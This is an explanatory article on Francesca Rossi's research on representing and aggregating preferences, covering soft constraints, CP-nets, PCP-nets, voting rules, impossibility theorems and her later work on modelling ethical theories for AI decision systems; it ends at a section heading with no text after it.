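# Francesca Rossi on preferences: CP-nets, preference aggregation and value alignment

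## How to describe one person's preferences

Francesca Rossi is an Italian computer scientist who studies how machines can store people's preferences, reason with them and combine them. She received her doctorate from the University of Pisa in 1993, taught at the University of Padova from 1998 to 2018, and joined IBM Research in 2015, where she became global leader for AI ethics in 2017. Her early field was constraint programming, in which a user states the conditions that a solution must meet, such as that no teacher is in two classrooms at once, and a general-purpose solver looks for one. Many such conditions are wishes rather than strict requirements, and in the 1990s she and her co-authors extended constraints so that a solution could meet them to a degree. That work led her to preferences in general, then to the preferences of groups, and from about 2015 to ethics. In *Moral Preferences*,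 a set of slides from 2016, Rossi noted that moral codes and preferences both set priorities over actions, and asked whether the tools for preferences could also be used for ethics.

Before she turned to ethics, Rossi wrote *A Short Introduction to Preferences* (2011) with two regular co-authors, K. Brent Venable and Toby Walsh. The book is for students and researchers who want the basic results of computational social choice, a field that joins economics and voting theory to AI and the study of computational complexity. It has 90 pages and five chapters: an introduction, preference modelling and reasoning, uncertainty, aggregation (mostly voting), and stable marriage problems, where the task is to pair the members of two groups so that no two people would both rather leave their partners for each other. The modelling chapter concentrates on two ways to write preferences down. Soft constraints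 give each option a level of satisfaction, usually a number, while CP-nets use only comparisons.

### Why nobody writes out the whole ranking

In this literature, a preference is an order over outcomes. An outcome is one complete option, such as a whole dinner, and it has a value for every feature, such as the main course, the wine and the fruit. The obvious way to record someone's preferences is to list all outcomes from best to worst, but this is practical only for a few features, because n yes-or-no features give 2^n outcomes. A person could rank the 8 dinners that three features give, but not the 1,048,576 that twenty give.

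People also leave gaps in their preferences. Someone who prefers fish to meat and peaches to strawberries has not yet settled whether they prefer fish with strawberries to meat with peaches. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) observe in *CP-Nets* that typical users lack the patience, and sometimes the ability, to give a detailed ranking or a numerical score for everything. Other gaps are deliberate. Rossi, Venable and Walsh (2008) point out in *Preferences in constraint satisfaction and optimization* that a person who judges by several criteria may rank one option above another only when it is at least as good on all of them. A person may also insist that two things should not be measured on the same scale.

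For these reasons the usual model is a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Two outcomes are incomparable when the person has neither ranked one above the other nor declared them equal. Incomparability is different from indifference. A diner who is indifferent between two dinners would accept either in place of the other, while a diner for whom they are incomparable has not settled how they compare.

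### Soft constraints: preferences as levels

A soft constraint assigns a level of satisfaction to each combination of values of the features it covers, whereas a hard constraint is either met or broken. Several researchers proposed versions of this idea in the early 1990s, each with a different scale. Stefano Bistarelli, Ugo Montanari and Rossi then introduced a common framework in 1995 and set it out at length in the *Journal of the ACM* in 1997. Most of the earlier versions are special cases of this framework, so anything proved for the framework also holds for them.

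The framework rests on a structure ⟨A, +, ×, **0**, **1**⟩, a kind of semiring:

- A is the set of levels.
- The operation + compares levels. Level b is at least as good as level a exactly when a + b = b.
- The operation × combines the levels from separate constraints into one level for the whole outcome.
- **0** is the worst level, and combining anything with it gives **0**. **1** is the best level, and combining with it changes nothing.

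The order and grouping of the terms make no difference to either operation, × distributes over +, and a + a = a. The symbols need not mean ordinary addition and multiplication. Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues (2003), in *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences*, list the standard instances, among them these:

| Instance | A | + | × | **0** | **1** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraints | false, true | or | and | false | true |
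| Fuzzy constraints | numbers from 0 to 1 | maximum | minimum | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted constraints | penalties from 0 upwards | minimum | ordinary sum | +∞ | 0 |

Rossi and colleagues illustrate the fuzzy kind with a plan for lunch and a swim. Fish with white wine has level 1, fish with red 0.8, meat with red 0.7 and meat with white 0.3. Fish has level 1 at noon and 0.8 at one o'clock, while meat has 0.8 at noon and 1 at one. Swimming at two after lunch at one has level 0, and the other timings have level 1. A plan's score is the lowest of its levels. Fish with white wine at noon and a swim at three gets min(1, 1, 1) = 1, which is optimal. Meat with red wine at one and a swim at three gets min(0.7, 1, 1) = 0.7. Any plan with lunch at one and a swim at two gets 0 whatever the meal, so a hard constraint fits into the same scheme.

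Taking the minimum is cautious, which suits medical or aerospace work, but it discards information. Fish with red wine scores min(0.8, 1, 1) at noon and min(0.8, 0.8, 1) at one o'clock. Both equal 0.8, although the later lunch falls short twice. Researchers call this the drowning effect, and lexicographic constraints avoid it by comparing the second-worst levels when the worst ones tie. In every instance of the framework, combination with × can never raise a level, so soft constraints can express only degrees of dissatisfaction. They cannot express that two things a diner likes are better together than either alone, and Rossi and her co-authors had to extend the framework to allow that.

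The levels in A may be only partially ordered, unlike in valued constraints, a rival proposal from the same year. For example, a level could be the set of wishes that an outcome fulfils, with one set better than another only when it contains the other. Two outcomes that each fulfil a single, different wish are then incomparable.

### CP-nets: preferences as comparisons

Soft constraints require a number, or some other level, for every combination. Most people find it easier to say "I prefer red wine to white" than "red wine 0.7, white wine 0.4", and many of their preferences are conditional, such as preferring red wine if there is meat. CP-nets, short for conditional preference networks, record these conditional preferences. Craig Boutilier, Ronen Brafman, Holger Hoos and David Poole invented them, presenting them in 1999 and giving the full account in 2004 with Carmel Domshlak. Rossi's later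 work linked CP-nets to soft constraints and extended them to uncertainty and to groups.

A CP-net has a graph and a set of tables. Each feature is a node in the graph. An arrow from one feature to another means that the preference over the second may depend on the value of the first, which is then a parent of the second. The table of a feature ranks its values, once for each combination of its parents' values. Rossi uses this dinner as her example:

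| Feature | Parent | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | none | fish over meat |
| Wine | main course | with fish, white over red; with meat, red over white |
| Fruit | none | peaches over strawberries |

Every entry holds "all else equal". "Fish over meat" means only that the person prefers a fish dinner to a meat dinner with the same wine and fruit. Four preference statements replace a ranking of eight dinners, and the difference grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty yes-or-no features with at most two parents each need at most 80 statements, while a ranking would have to order more than a million outcomes.

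To compare dinners that differ in several features, one changes a single feature at a time. A worsening flip changes one feature to a value that its table ranks lower, given the other features. One outcome dominates another if a chain of worsening flips leads from the first to the second. For example, a diner who starts with fish, white wine and peaches can switch to red wine, then to meat, then back to white wine, and finally to strawberries. Each switch is a worsening flip, and the chain ends with meat, white wine and strawberries, the worst dinner.

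Eight dinners make 28 pairs. In 12 of them the dinners differ in one feature, so a table orders them directly. Chains of flips order another 10. The remaining 6 are incomparable, because one dinner has the better fruit and the other has the better combination of main course and wine. For example, fish with white wine and strawberries can't be ranked against fish with red wine and peaches, because the person hasn't said whether the wine or the fruit matters more. Boutilier and colleagues proved that when the graph is acyclic, meaning no trail of arrows leads back to its start, flips put one outcome above another exactly when every complete ranking that obeys the tables does too.

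Less obviously, these preferences put the four combinations of main course and wine in a complete order: fish with white, fish with red, meat with red, meat with white. The second goes against the wine preference and the third against the preference for fish, and the third ranks lower even though the diner never said that the main course mattered more than the wine. This happens because the all-else-equal reading gives parents priority over their children, and anyone who draws the arrows should know that they imply this priority.

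Finding the best dinner takes one sweep through the graph:

1. Put the features in an order in which parents come before their children, here main course, wine, fruit.
2. Give the first feature its best value: fish.
3. Give each later feature its best value in light of the choices already made: white wine, because the main course is fish, and then peaches.

The result is fish, white wine and peaches. An acyclic CP-net with strict preferences has exactly one best outcome, and the number of steps needed to find it grows only in proportion to the number of features. The sweep also works when some choices are already fixed. If the host has already bought meat, it gives meat, red wine and peaches. Boutilier and colleagues describe a medical record that rearranges itself this way. By default, it hides a CT scan and shows an X-ray with its segmentation. When a reader zooms in on part of the scan,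 the sweep runs again with that choice fixed, and the record shows the plain X-ray and a summary of the physician's notes.

### Which to use, and how to use both

With soft constraints, it is easy to compare two given outcomes by computing their levels, but finding the best outcome can take exponentially long. An acyclic CP-net makes the best outcome quick to find, though comparing two given outcomes may take very long. Soft constraints suit problems with costs, penalties and firm limits, while CP-nets suit people who can state conditional tastes but would have to make up the numbers. According to Rossi and colleagues, neither formalism can in general reproduce the other's full orderings without a blow-up in size or time.

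Some problems need both constraints and CP-nets. Domshlak and colleagues were thinking of product configuration, where the maker has compatibility rules and delivery times and the customer has tastes. Their method turns an acyclic CP-net into weighted constraints. It gives a weight of 1 to each feature with no children, then works back up the graph. A parent's weight is the sum, over its children, of the child's weight times the number of values the child can take. Each feature adds a penalty equal to its weight times the rank of its value, where the best value has rank 0.

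In Rossi's dinner, wine and fruit have weight 1. Wine has two values and is the only child of the main course, which therefore has weight 1 × 2 = 2. The totals are as follows, and a lower total is better:

| Dinner | Main course | Wine | Fruit | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, white, peaches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish, red, peaches | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fish, white, strawberries | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
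| Fish, red, strawberries | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Meat, red, peaches | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Meat, white, peaches | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Meat, red, strawberries | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Meat, white, strawberries | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

All 22 ordered pairs keep their order, as Domshlak and colleagues proved must happen for every acyclic CP-net. Of the 6 incomparable pairs, three become ties, and in the other three the numbers put a fish dinner with strawberries above a meat dinner with peaches, a judgement the diner never made. Comparing dinners this way is quick, but it loses the incomparability. A second scheme in the same paper, which compares sequences of numbers from left to right, forces a strict order on every incomparable pair. Domshlak and colleagues think ties are more reasonable, since a tie leaves the choice to the user.

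The same penalties can also express hard limits. Suppose the budget covers white wine or peaches but not both. A hard constraint gives that combination an infinite penalty, and two dinners then tie for the lowest total penalty, which is 1: fish with red wine and peaches, and fish with white wine and strawberries. In the CP-net these two are incomparable and no affordable dinner dominates either, so here the penalties agree with the original preferences.

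### What goes wrong

Comparing two outcomes means searching for a chain of flips from one to the other, and the search can run into dead ends. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers black to white for both jacket and trousers, wants a red shirt when the two match, and wants a white shirt when they differ. This person prefers a black jacket with white trousers and a white shirt to a white jacket with white trousers and a red shirt, because the second outfit can be turned into the first by improving the jacket to black and then the shirt to white. But a program that improves the trousers first can't reach the better outfit, because no later improvement will turn them white again. In larger nets, a feature may have to change back and forth many times before the chain reaches the better outcome.

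How bad this gets depends on the shape of the graph. For yes-or-no features, and with a fixed limit on the number of parents in the second and third rows, the results are:

| Graph | Cost of deciding dominance |
|---|---|
| Tree (at most one parent per feature) | proportional to the number of features |
| Polytree (no loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows) | polynomial |
| At most one directed path between any two features | NP-complete |
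| Any graph, cycles included | PSPACE-complete |

Every known method for solving NP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case, and PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard. Boutilier and colleagues established the results in the middle two rows and gave a quadratic-time method for trees. *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (Bigot, Fargier and colleagues, 2013) reduced the time for trees to the figure shown, and *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2008) proved the result in the last row.

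Often it is enough to find an order that contradicts none of a person's preferences. For example, a shop that lists products for a customer can put incomparable products in either order. Boutilier and colleagues showed that an acyclic CP-net yields an order consistent with the customer's preferences for m products and n features in time proportional to n × m².

An acyclic CP-net with strict preferences is always consistent, but a cyclic one may rank an outcome above itself. Goldsmith and colleagues give an abstract example that can be restated in terms of food. A diner prefers meat with red wine and fish with white wine, but also prefers white wine with meat and red wine with fish. Each preference is consistent on its own, but together they rank white wine with meat above red with meat, white with fish above white with meat, red with fish above white with fish, and red with meat above red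 with fish, which completes a loop. Deciding whether an arbitrary CP-net contains such a loop is also PSPACE-complete.

Indifference can cause the same problem in an acyclic graph. Suppose someone is indifferent between fish and meat for dinner, but wants white wine with fish and red with meat. If each preference holds all else equal, fish with white is better than fish with red, which is as good as meat with red, which is better than meat with white, which is as good as fish with white. Fish with white is therefore better than itself, which is a contradiction. Boutilier and colleagues conclude that a user should not declare two values equal and then let another strict preference depend on which of them holds.

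That diner's taste fits a CP-net if the arrows run both ways, so that the wine depends on the food and the food on the wine. The diner then prefers matching pairs to mixed ones, and the preferences don't form a loop. No acyclic CP-net can express this, because at least one of the two features in an acyclic graph has no parent. The preference on that feature is therefore the same in every context, whereas this diner's preference on each feature reverses with the other. The four combinations of food and wine allow 24 strict rankings, and 8 of them put two dinners that differ in both features in the top two places. Those 8 fit no acyclic CP-net, and Goldsmith and colleagues note that the share of rankings that do fit shrinks exponentially as the number of features grows. Boutilier and colleagues defend acyclic CP-nets on the grounds that they found it hard to think of natural cyclic examples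 in most domains, because a cycle implies that all its features matter equally. They also suggest merging the interdependent features into one, "food and wine", which makes the table longer.

In a standard CP-net, any two outcomes that differ in a single feature must also be comparable, so a diner with no settled view on peaches and strawberries has to make one up.

### PCP-nets: when the person is not sure

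In her part of the conference tutorial *CP-nets* (Allen, Goldsmith and Rossi, 2016), Rossi asks, "What if we are not really sure that we prefer Paris to Rome?" Her answer is the probabilistic CP-net, or PCP-net, which keeps the graph of a CP-net but replaces each ranking in the tables with a probability for every possible ranking. Two teams published the idea in 2013, Bigot's in France and one that included Rossi and her doctoral student Cristina Cornelio (Cornelio, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2013, *Updates and Uncertainty in CP-Nets*).

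The probabilities can stand for several things, and the mathematics is the same for all of them. Bigot and colleagues mention a person who "most often" wants parmesan on pasta bolognese, which they represent as a preference with probability 0.9. *Reasoning with PCP-Nets* (Cornelio, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2021), a later and fuller treatment, adds measurement error, uncertainty about someone else's tastes, and the share of a population that holds a preference.

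Suppose the diner prefers fish to meat with probability 0.8, white wine to red with probability 0.9 when eating fish, red wine to white with probability 0.7 when eating meat, and peaches to strawberries with probability 0.6. Picking one ranking from each of the four rows gives one of 16 ordinary CP-nets. The probability of each net is the product of the probabilities of its four rankings, so Rossi's original dinner net has probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.30. The probability that fish, white wine and peaches is the best dinner is higher, 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.43, because it does not depend on which wine the diner prefers with meat.

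Dominance also becomes a probability, which is the total probability of all the CP-nets in which one outcome dominates the other. For example, fish with red wine dominates meat with white wine and the same fruit if the diner prefers fish to meat and prefers red to white with at least one of the two main courses. The probability of this is 0.8 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.584.

"The best outcome" can now mean either the top of the most probable ranking or the outcome most likely to be ranked first, and the two can differ. Cornelio and colleagues show this with one feature that has three values. The rankings a, b, c and a, c, b each have probability 0.3, and c, b, a has probability 0.4. The most probable ranking puts c first, but a is the favourite with probability 0.6. A recommender designed to be right as often as possible should therefore offer a, while someone who wants the likeliest complete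 picture of the person's preferences should take the third ranking, which makes c the best outcome.

Exact dominance probabilities are at least as hard to compute as dominance in CP-nets, so Cornelio and colleagues devised lower and upper bounds that are quick to compute for polytrees with yes-or-no features. In one five-feature example, the true value is 0.10867 and the bounds are 0.108 and 0.12. On randomly generated nets with up to 30 features, the gap between the bounds averaged between 0.1 and 0.2. The lower bound was within 0.006 of the true value on average, though they could check this only for nets of up to seven features.

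All these calculations assume that the rows are independent, meaning that knowing one preference doesn't help predict another. Cornelio and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true, since people who prefer fish to meat often prefer wine to beer as well. A PCP-net cannot represent that link, and they leave removing the independence assumption to future work.

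## How to combine the preferences of several people

A host who cooks one dinner for several guests has to turn their separate preferences into a single choice, a task called preference aggregation. In *mCP nets*, Rossi, Venable and Walsh (2004) keep each guest's CP-net unchanged and let the guests vote on pairs of outcomes. An mCP-net is a set of CP-nets, one for each of m people, whose preferences are combined by a voting rule.

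A person may leave a feature unranked as long as someone else ranks it. Leaving it unranked means the person is indifferent to it. A person's preferences may also depend on someone else's choice. In the paper's example, Bob wants cheese if his girlfriend Alice has cheese, and dessert if she has dessert. Bob's net therefore includes Alice's last course as a feature that only she ranks.

### Five voting rules

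Given two outcomes, each person prefers one of them, is indifferent, or finds them incomparable. Rossi and her co-authors define five rules that turn these answers into a group comparison:

| Rule | An outcome is better than another when |
|---|---|
| Pareto | everyone prefers it or is indifferent |
| Majority | its supporters outnumber the other outcome's supporters and the people who cannot compare the two, added together |
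| Max | its supporters outnumber each of those two groups taken separately |
| Lexicographic | the most important person who is not indifferent prefers it |
| Rank | its ranks add up to a smaller total |

For the rank rule, each person's best outcome has rank 0. The rank of any other outcome is the length of the shortest chain of worsening flips from the best outcome to it. An outcome is optimal under a rule when no other outcome is better under that rule.

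Majority and max differ only when some people cannot compare the outcomes. Suppose two of four guests prefer a first dinner to a second, one prefers the second, and one cannot compare them. The first dinner is better under max because the two guests who prefer it outnumber each of the other groups, which have one guest each. It is not better under majority because those two groups together also have two guests.

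The paper's main example has three guests. Alice and Carol prefer fish to beef, and Bob prefers beef to fish. All three want white wine with fish and red wine with beef. The wine depends on the main course in every net, so each guest has a complete order:

- Alice and Carol: fish with white, fish with red, beef with red, beef with white.
- Bob: beef with red, beef with white, fish with white, fish with red.

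Under Pareto, fish with white is better than fish with red, and beef with red is better than beef with white. The guests disagree about the remaining two dinners, so both are optimal. Under majority and max, fish with white is the only optimal dinner, because it beats fish with red by three votes to none and each beef dinner by two to one. The lexicographic result is fish with white if Alice or Carol comes first and beef with red if Bob does. The ranks are as follows:

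| Dinner | Alice | Bob | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, white | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fish, red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Beef, white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Beef, red | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

### How the rank rule can overrule everyone

Fish with white wins again, but beef with white beats beef with red with the lower score, 3 to 4, although all three guests want red wine with beef. This happens because the score depends on the shortest chain of flips. For Alice, beef with white is one flip from fish with white, because only the main course changes. Beef with red is two flips away, because the wine changes too, even though she prefers it to beef with white.

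The paper's second theorem states that if one outcome is Pareto better than another, it is also rank better. This is false for the paper's example guests under its definition of rank. Measuring rank by the longest chain would fix the rule, because any chain that leads to one outcome can be extended to any outcome that the first one dominates. The totals would then be 2 for fish with white, 4 for beef with red, 5 for fish with red and 7 for beef with white.

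Some later authors have not made that change. Rossi, Venable and Walsh repeat the shortest-chain definition in *Aggregating preferences cannot be fair*. Lukasiewicz and Malizia also keep it in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2022), but note that it can contradict a person's own preferences. They report that Haret and colleagues use the longest chain for a more general kind of CP-net.

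Lukasiewicz and Malizia also proved that, in an acyclic net with yes-or-no features, an outcome's shortest-chain rank equals the number of features in which it differs from the person's best outcome. One can therefore find a rank-optimal outcome by choosing, for each feature separately, the value that appears in the most people's best outcomes.

That procedure can choose an outcome that everyone likes less than another. Suppose three residents are deciding whether their town should build a pool, a library and a park. The first opposes the park, the second the library and the third the pool. Each resident wants both of the other projects if the one they oppose is not built, and neither if it is. Each resident's best outcome therefore has two projects. Building all three differs from each of these best outcomes in one feature, so its total rank is 3, the lowest of the eight outcomes, which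 makes it rank-optimal. Yet every resident would rather build nothing. The first resident, for example, prefers each successive outcome as the town drops the pool, then the library, then the park. The 2004 paper's claim that a rank-optimal outcome is always Pareto optimal is therefore also false.

### Whether a best outcome exists, and how hard it is to find

Rossi and her co-authors also claim that all five rules always have an optimal outcome. They argue that no rule can put each of two outcomes above the other, so there can be no cycles. This excludes cycles of two outcomes but not of three. Suppose the guests rank three main courses:

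- Alice: fish, beef, pasta.
- Bob: beef, pasta, fish.
- Carol: pasta, fish, beef.

Fish beats beef, beef beats pasta, and pasta beats fish, each by two votes to one. Every dish loses to another, so none is optimal under majority or max. The claim does hold for the other three rules, which are transitive, meaning that if a is better than b and b is better than c, then a is better than c.

Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018) worked out how hard the Pareto and majority questions are, and their 2022 paper with the same main title added max and rank. These are the results for acyclic nets with yes-or-no features in which everyone ranks every feature. Except in the rank row, the NP-type upper bounds also assume a limit on the number of paths between features.

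| Rule | Is one outcome better than another? | Is an outcome optimal? | Does an optimal outcome exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | NP-complete | co-NP-complete | always |
| Majority | NP-complete | co-NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Max | Θ₂ᴾ-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₃ᴾ-complete |
| Rank | P-complete | P-complete | always |

A "no" answer to a co-NP-complete question has a short proof, which here is a better outcome and the chains of flips that support it. The classes with subscripts are harder still. With known methods, a Σ₂ᴾ-complete question takes two nested exponential searches, one to propose an outcome and one to look for something better, and a Σ₃ᴾ-complete question takes three. Max is harder than majority because it requires an exact count of the people on each side, whereas majority only requires finding enough supporters.

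The 2004 paper had only exponential-time methods for the rank rule. Defining rank by counting features makes the rule fast to compute, though it also breaks unanimity. However, Malizia (2018), in *More Complexity Results about Reasoning over (m)CP-nets*, proved that the rank problems are P-complete, so spreading the work over many processors probably helps little.

### Voting on one feature at a time

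All five rules need everyone's whole net. In sequential voting, the group votes on one feature, announces the result and moves on to the next. Alice, Bob and Carol would choose fish by two votes to one and then white wine unanimously, and nobody would have to say which wine they want with beef. With twenty yes-or-no features, each person answers twenty questions, whereas a whole net can hold dozens of preference statements even if no feature has more than two parents. Sequential voting also doesn't require searching for chains of flips.

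The order of the votes can change the outcome. Suppose all three guests prefer red wine whatever the food, and want beef with red wine but fish with white. If the host asks about the main course first, guests who expect white wine will vote for fish. They then vote for red wine and get fish with red, although all of them prefer beef with red. Researchers call such results multiple election paradoxes. If the guests had voted on the wine first, they would have chosen beef with red.

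To avoid them, Jérôme Lang proposed a condition called O-legality. CP-nets are O-legal when the features can be put in one order, O, such that no feature depends on a later one in any of the nets. The nets can otherwise have different arrows. The three residents' nets are not O-legal, because the first resident has to know about the park before voting on the pool, while the third has to know about the pool before voting on the park.

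If the nets are O-legal and the features are yes-or-no, no outcome is majority better than the result of sequential majority voting. Any other outcome must differ from the winner, and there is a first feature in the voting order where it does. Anyone who prefers the other outcome must also prefer its value for that feature, because no chain of improving flips can change an earlier feature and then change it back. If a majority preferred the other outcome, that value would have won the vote. A majority cycle like the one between fish, beef and pasta can therefore occur only if a feature has at least three values or the nets are not O-legal.

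O-legality is a demanding condition, since it fails if just one guest matches the wine to the food and another matches the food to the wine. Lukasiewicz and Malizia describe several ways around this problem. For example, the group can vote on the interdependent features together, or compare only outcomes that differ in one feature and choose a winner from the resulting graph.

### Why incomparability does not escape Arrow's theorem

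In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that combine complete rankings into a complete group ranking. With at least two voters and three outcomes, no such rule can have all of these properties:

- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers a to b, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's comparison of a and b depends only on how people compare those two.
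- **No dictator:** there is nobody whose every preference becomes the group's preference.

Partial orders seem to avoid the problem, because the group can leave a disputed pair incomparable. The 2004 paper called the Pareto rule fair for this reason. The rule has all three properties, since a single dissenter can stop anyone's preference from becoming the group's.

In *Aggregating preferences cannot be fair*, Rossi and colleagues introduced a stricter test. They define a weak dictator as someone whom the group never contradicts. Whenever this person prefers a to b, the group either prefers a to b or leaves them incomparable. Their first theorem required everyone's order to have a single top and a single bottom. Pini, Rossi and colleagues, in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, removed that restriction in 2008. They proved that there is at least one weak dictator under these conditions:

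- There are at least two people and three outcomes.
- Each person may have any transitive order, with ties and incomparable pairs.
- The group's order is also transitive, and either all its top outcomes are tied with one another or all its bottom outcomes are.
- The rule satisfies unanimity and independence.

The proof works by finding a pivotal person. In the case where the bottom outcomes of the group's order are tied, everyone starts by ranking b last, so the group does too. Then b moves from last to first place in one person's order at a time. The group cannot rank b in the middle, with a above it and c below. If it did, everyone could raise c above a without changing any comparison with b. Unanimity would then require the group to rank c above a, while transitivity would still require a above c.

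So at some person's turn, b jumps from the bottom of the group's order to the top. Let that person rank a above b and b above c. The votes on a and b are the same as just before the jump, so the group puts a above b. The votes on b and c are the same as just after the jump, so the group does not put c above b. The group therefore cannot put c above a or tie them, whatever everyone else thinks of that pair. The rest of the proof extends this to pairs that include b.

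Under the Pareto rule, everyone is a weak dictator, meaning that the group can never reverse anyone's preference. If Bob prefers beef with red to fish with white, the group can't rank fish with white above beef with red. The theorem doesn't cover the group's order for the three guests, because that order has two incomparable dinners at the top and two at the bottom, but each guest still has this power by the definition of the Pareto rule. The name is harsh, since everyone shares the power. Because the group can leave options incomparable, everyone can have a veto and no one can impose a preference. If 99 people prefer A to B and one prefers B to A, the rule leaves A and B incomparable, so a host choosing between them still has no decision.

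The lexicographic rule makes the first person in its order a dictator. The rank rule violates independence, because adding or removing other outcomes can change the ranks of a and b. The majority rule can produce cycles, so its result is not always an order.

Pini and colleagues found conditions under which majority works even without a weak dictator. One condition is that, however people order their incomparable pairs, every set of three outcomes includes one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second or one that nobody ranks third. The guests choosing fish or beef meet this condition because they have only two different rankings. The guests choosing among fish, beef and pasta do not, since each dish comes first for one guest, second for another and third for the other.

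### Strategic voting

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that choose a single winner from complete rankings. If at least three outcomes can win and there is no dictator, someone can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences. *Strategic voting when aggregating partially ordered preferences* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2006) extended the theorem to partial orders without ties and to rules that return a set of winners. With at least two people and at least three outcomes, if any outcome can be the sole winner and nobody can gain by lying, there must be a weak dictator, meaning someone who always has at least one of their top outcomes among the winners. The 2008 article proves the same result with a revised definition of gaining by a lie.

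Voters can still vote strategically under a rule that has weak dictators. This example adapts one from the 2006 paper to three dinner guests voting under the Pareto rule. Two guests prefer fish to beef and cannot compare pasta with either. The third prefers fish to beef and beef to pasta. If she votes honestly, all three rank fish above beef, so beef loses and the winners are fish and pasta. If she pretends that she cannot compare any of the dishes, beef also wins.

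This can benefit her. Suppose she values fish at 1, beef at 0.9 and pasta at 0, and the host draws lots among the winners. Honesty gives her 0.5 on average, and pretending gives her about 0.63. This is manipulation under the 2008 definition, because pretending adds beef to the winners and she likes beef better than pasta, one of the honest winners. Partial orders thus give people a new way to lie about their preferences, by claiming not to know them.

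### Missing preferences

So far, a gap in someone's ranking has meant that the person cannot compare two outcomes, but it can also mean that they have not revealed their preference yet. A possible winner is an outcome that wins for at least one way of filling in the missing preferences, and a necessary winner is one that wins for all of them. Suppose five guests choose between fish and beef by majority vote. If three have voted for fish, fish is a necessary winner and the host can stop asking. If two have voted for each, both are possible winners, and the last guest's vote decides between them.

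Pini, Rossi, Venable and Walsh showed in 2007 that the sets of possible and necessary winners are generally hard to compute, or even to approximate well. They also identified voting rules for which the sets are easy to compute, and used the sets to decide which questions to ask next.

### PCP-nets as a summary of a group

Rossi, Cornelio and others have also used PCP-nets to combine a group's O-legal CP-nets into one net. The simplest way is to set the probability of each preference to the share of people who hold it. For Alice, Bob and Carol, fish over beef has probability 2/3, and both wine preferences have probability 1. The probability of being the best dinner is then 2/3 for fish with white and 1/3 for beef with red, which matches the share of guests who favour each.

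The summary is less accurate when preferences are correlated, because the PCP-net assumes they are independent. Suppose half of a group prefers fish and peaches, while the other half prefers meat and strawberries. Each preference has probability 1/2, so the PCP-net gives fish with strawberries a probability of 1/4 of being the best meal, although it is nobody's favourite.

### Stable marriage with partial orders

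In a stable marriage problem, such as matching doctors to hospitals, the group needs a set of pairs instead of one shared outcome. When preferences are partial orders, a matching is weakly stable if no doctor and hospital both strictly prefer each other to their current partners. Such a matching can always be found by completing each partial order into a full ranking and then running the standard procedure, in which doctors apply to hospitals in order of preference and each hospital keeps its best applicant so far.

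With strict, complete rankings, this procedure gives every doctor the best place they could get in any stable matching. With partial orders, there may be no matching that does so. Suppose two doctors both prefer the first of two hospitals, each hospital has one place, and the first hospital cannot compare the doctors. Both possible matchings are weakly stable, but each doctor prefers the one that places them at the first hospital. Whoever fills in that hospital's missing preference therefore decides which doctor goes there.

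## How to check preferences against ethical priorities

A voting rule takes people's preferences as they are. If every guest prefers one dinner to another, any rule with Arrow's unanimity property ranks the preferred dinner higher, even if serving it would be wrong. In the talk *Moral Preferences*, Rossi gave the example of a butler robot that should not cook the cat when it has to make dinner and the fridge is empty.

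The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, funded work to study such limits. Its grant page, *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*, lists Rossi as primary investigator and the amount as $275,000. Her project slides from January 2017, which have the same title, list her partners as the psychologist Joshua Greene, the philosopher John Tasioulas, her long-time co-author Venable, and Brian Williams, who works on robotics and on scheduling under uncertainty.

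In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (2016), Greene, Rossi and three colleagues described difficulties with each of the main traditions in ethics. Rules about duties are easy to program but rigid, calculations of consequences are complex and can go wrong, and virtue takes long training with no clear standard of success. Even "don't lie" is of little use to a machine that can't tell which statements are lies. A rule can also lead to an unacceptable result or give no answer in a case nobody foresaw. The team suggested starting with simple rules and letting the machine learn when to trust a cost-benefit calculation instead.

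### Why one formalism may serve both

Rossi argues for reusing preference tools because ethical theories and conditional preferences have the same form. In the 2016 talk, she described an ethical theory as a function that takes a context and returns a partial order over actions. A language for conditional preferences may therefore also work for ethical theories.

The argument does not show that every ethical theory fits every preference language. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, matched theories to formalisms:

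| Ethical view | Formalism | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Duties (deontology) | Hard constraints | An action is permissible if it meets every constraint, and obligatory if it is the only one that does |
| Greatest total utility (utilitarianism) | Weighted constraints | Minimising total cost amounts to maximising total utility |
| One violation spoils the whole action | Fuzzy constraints | An action is only as good as its worst part |
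| Theories that rank actions without numbers | CP-nets | Each comparison can depend on context |

Constraints and CP-nets do not always match ethical theories closely. Kant did not define wrong actions as a list of forbidden combinations of variable values, so a designer might need separate constraints for each field, such as medicine or driving. CP-nets also cannot represent some ethical orderings, and comparing two options may take too long for a machine that must act at once.

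CP-nets can also express what someone ought to do after breaking a rule, such as apologising for a broken promise. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explored this use. A loop in such a net means the norms contradict each other.

### Where ethics enters a group decision

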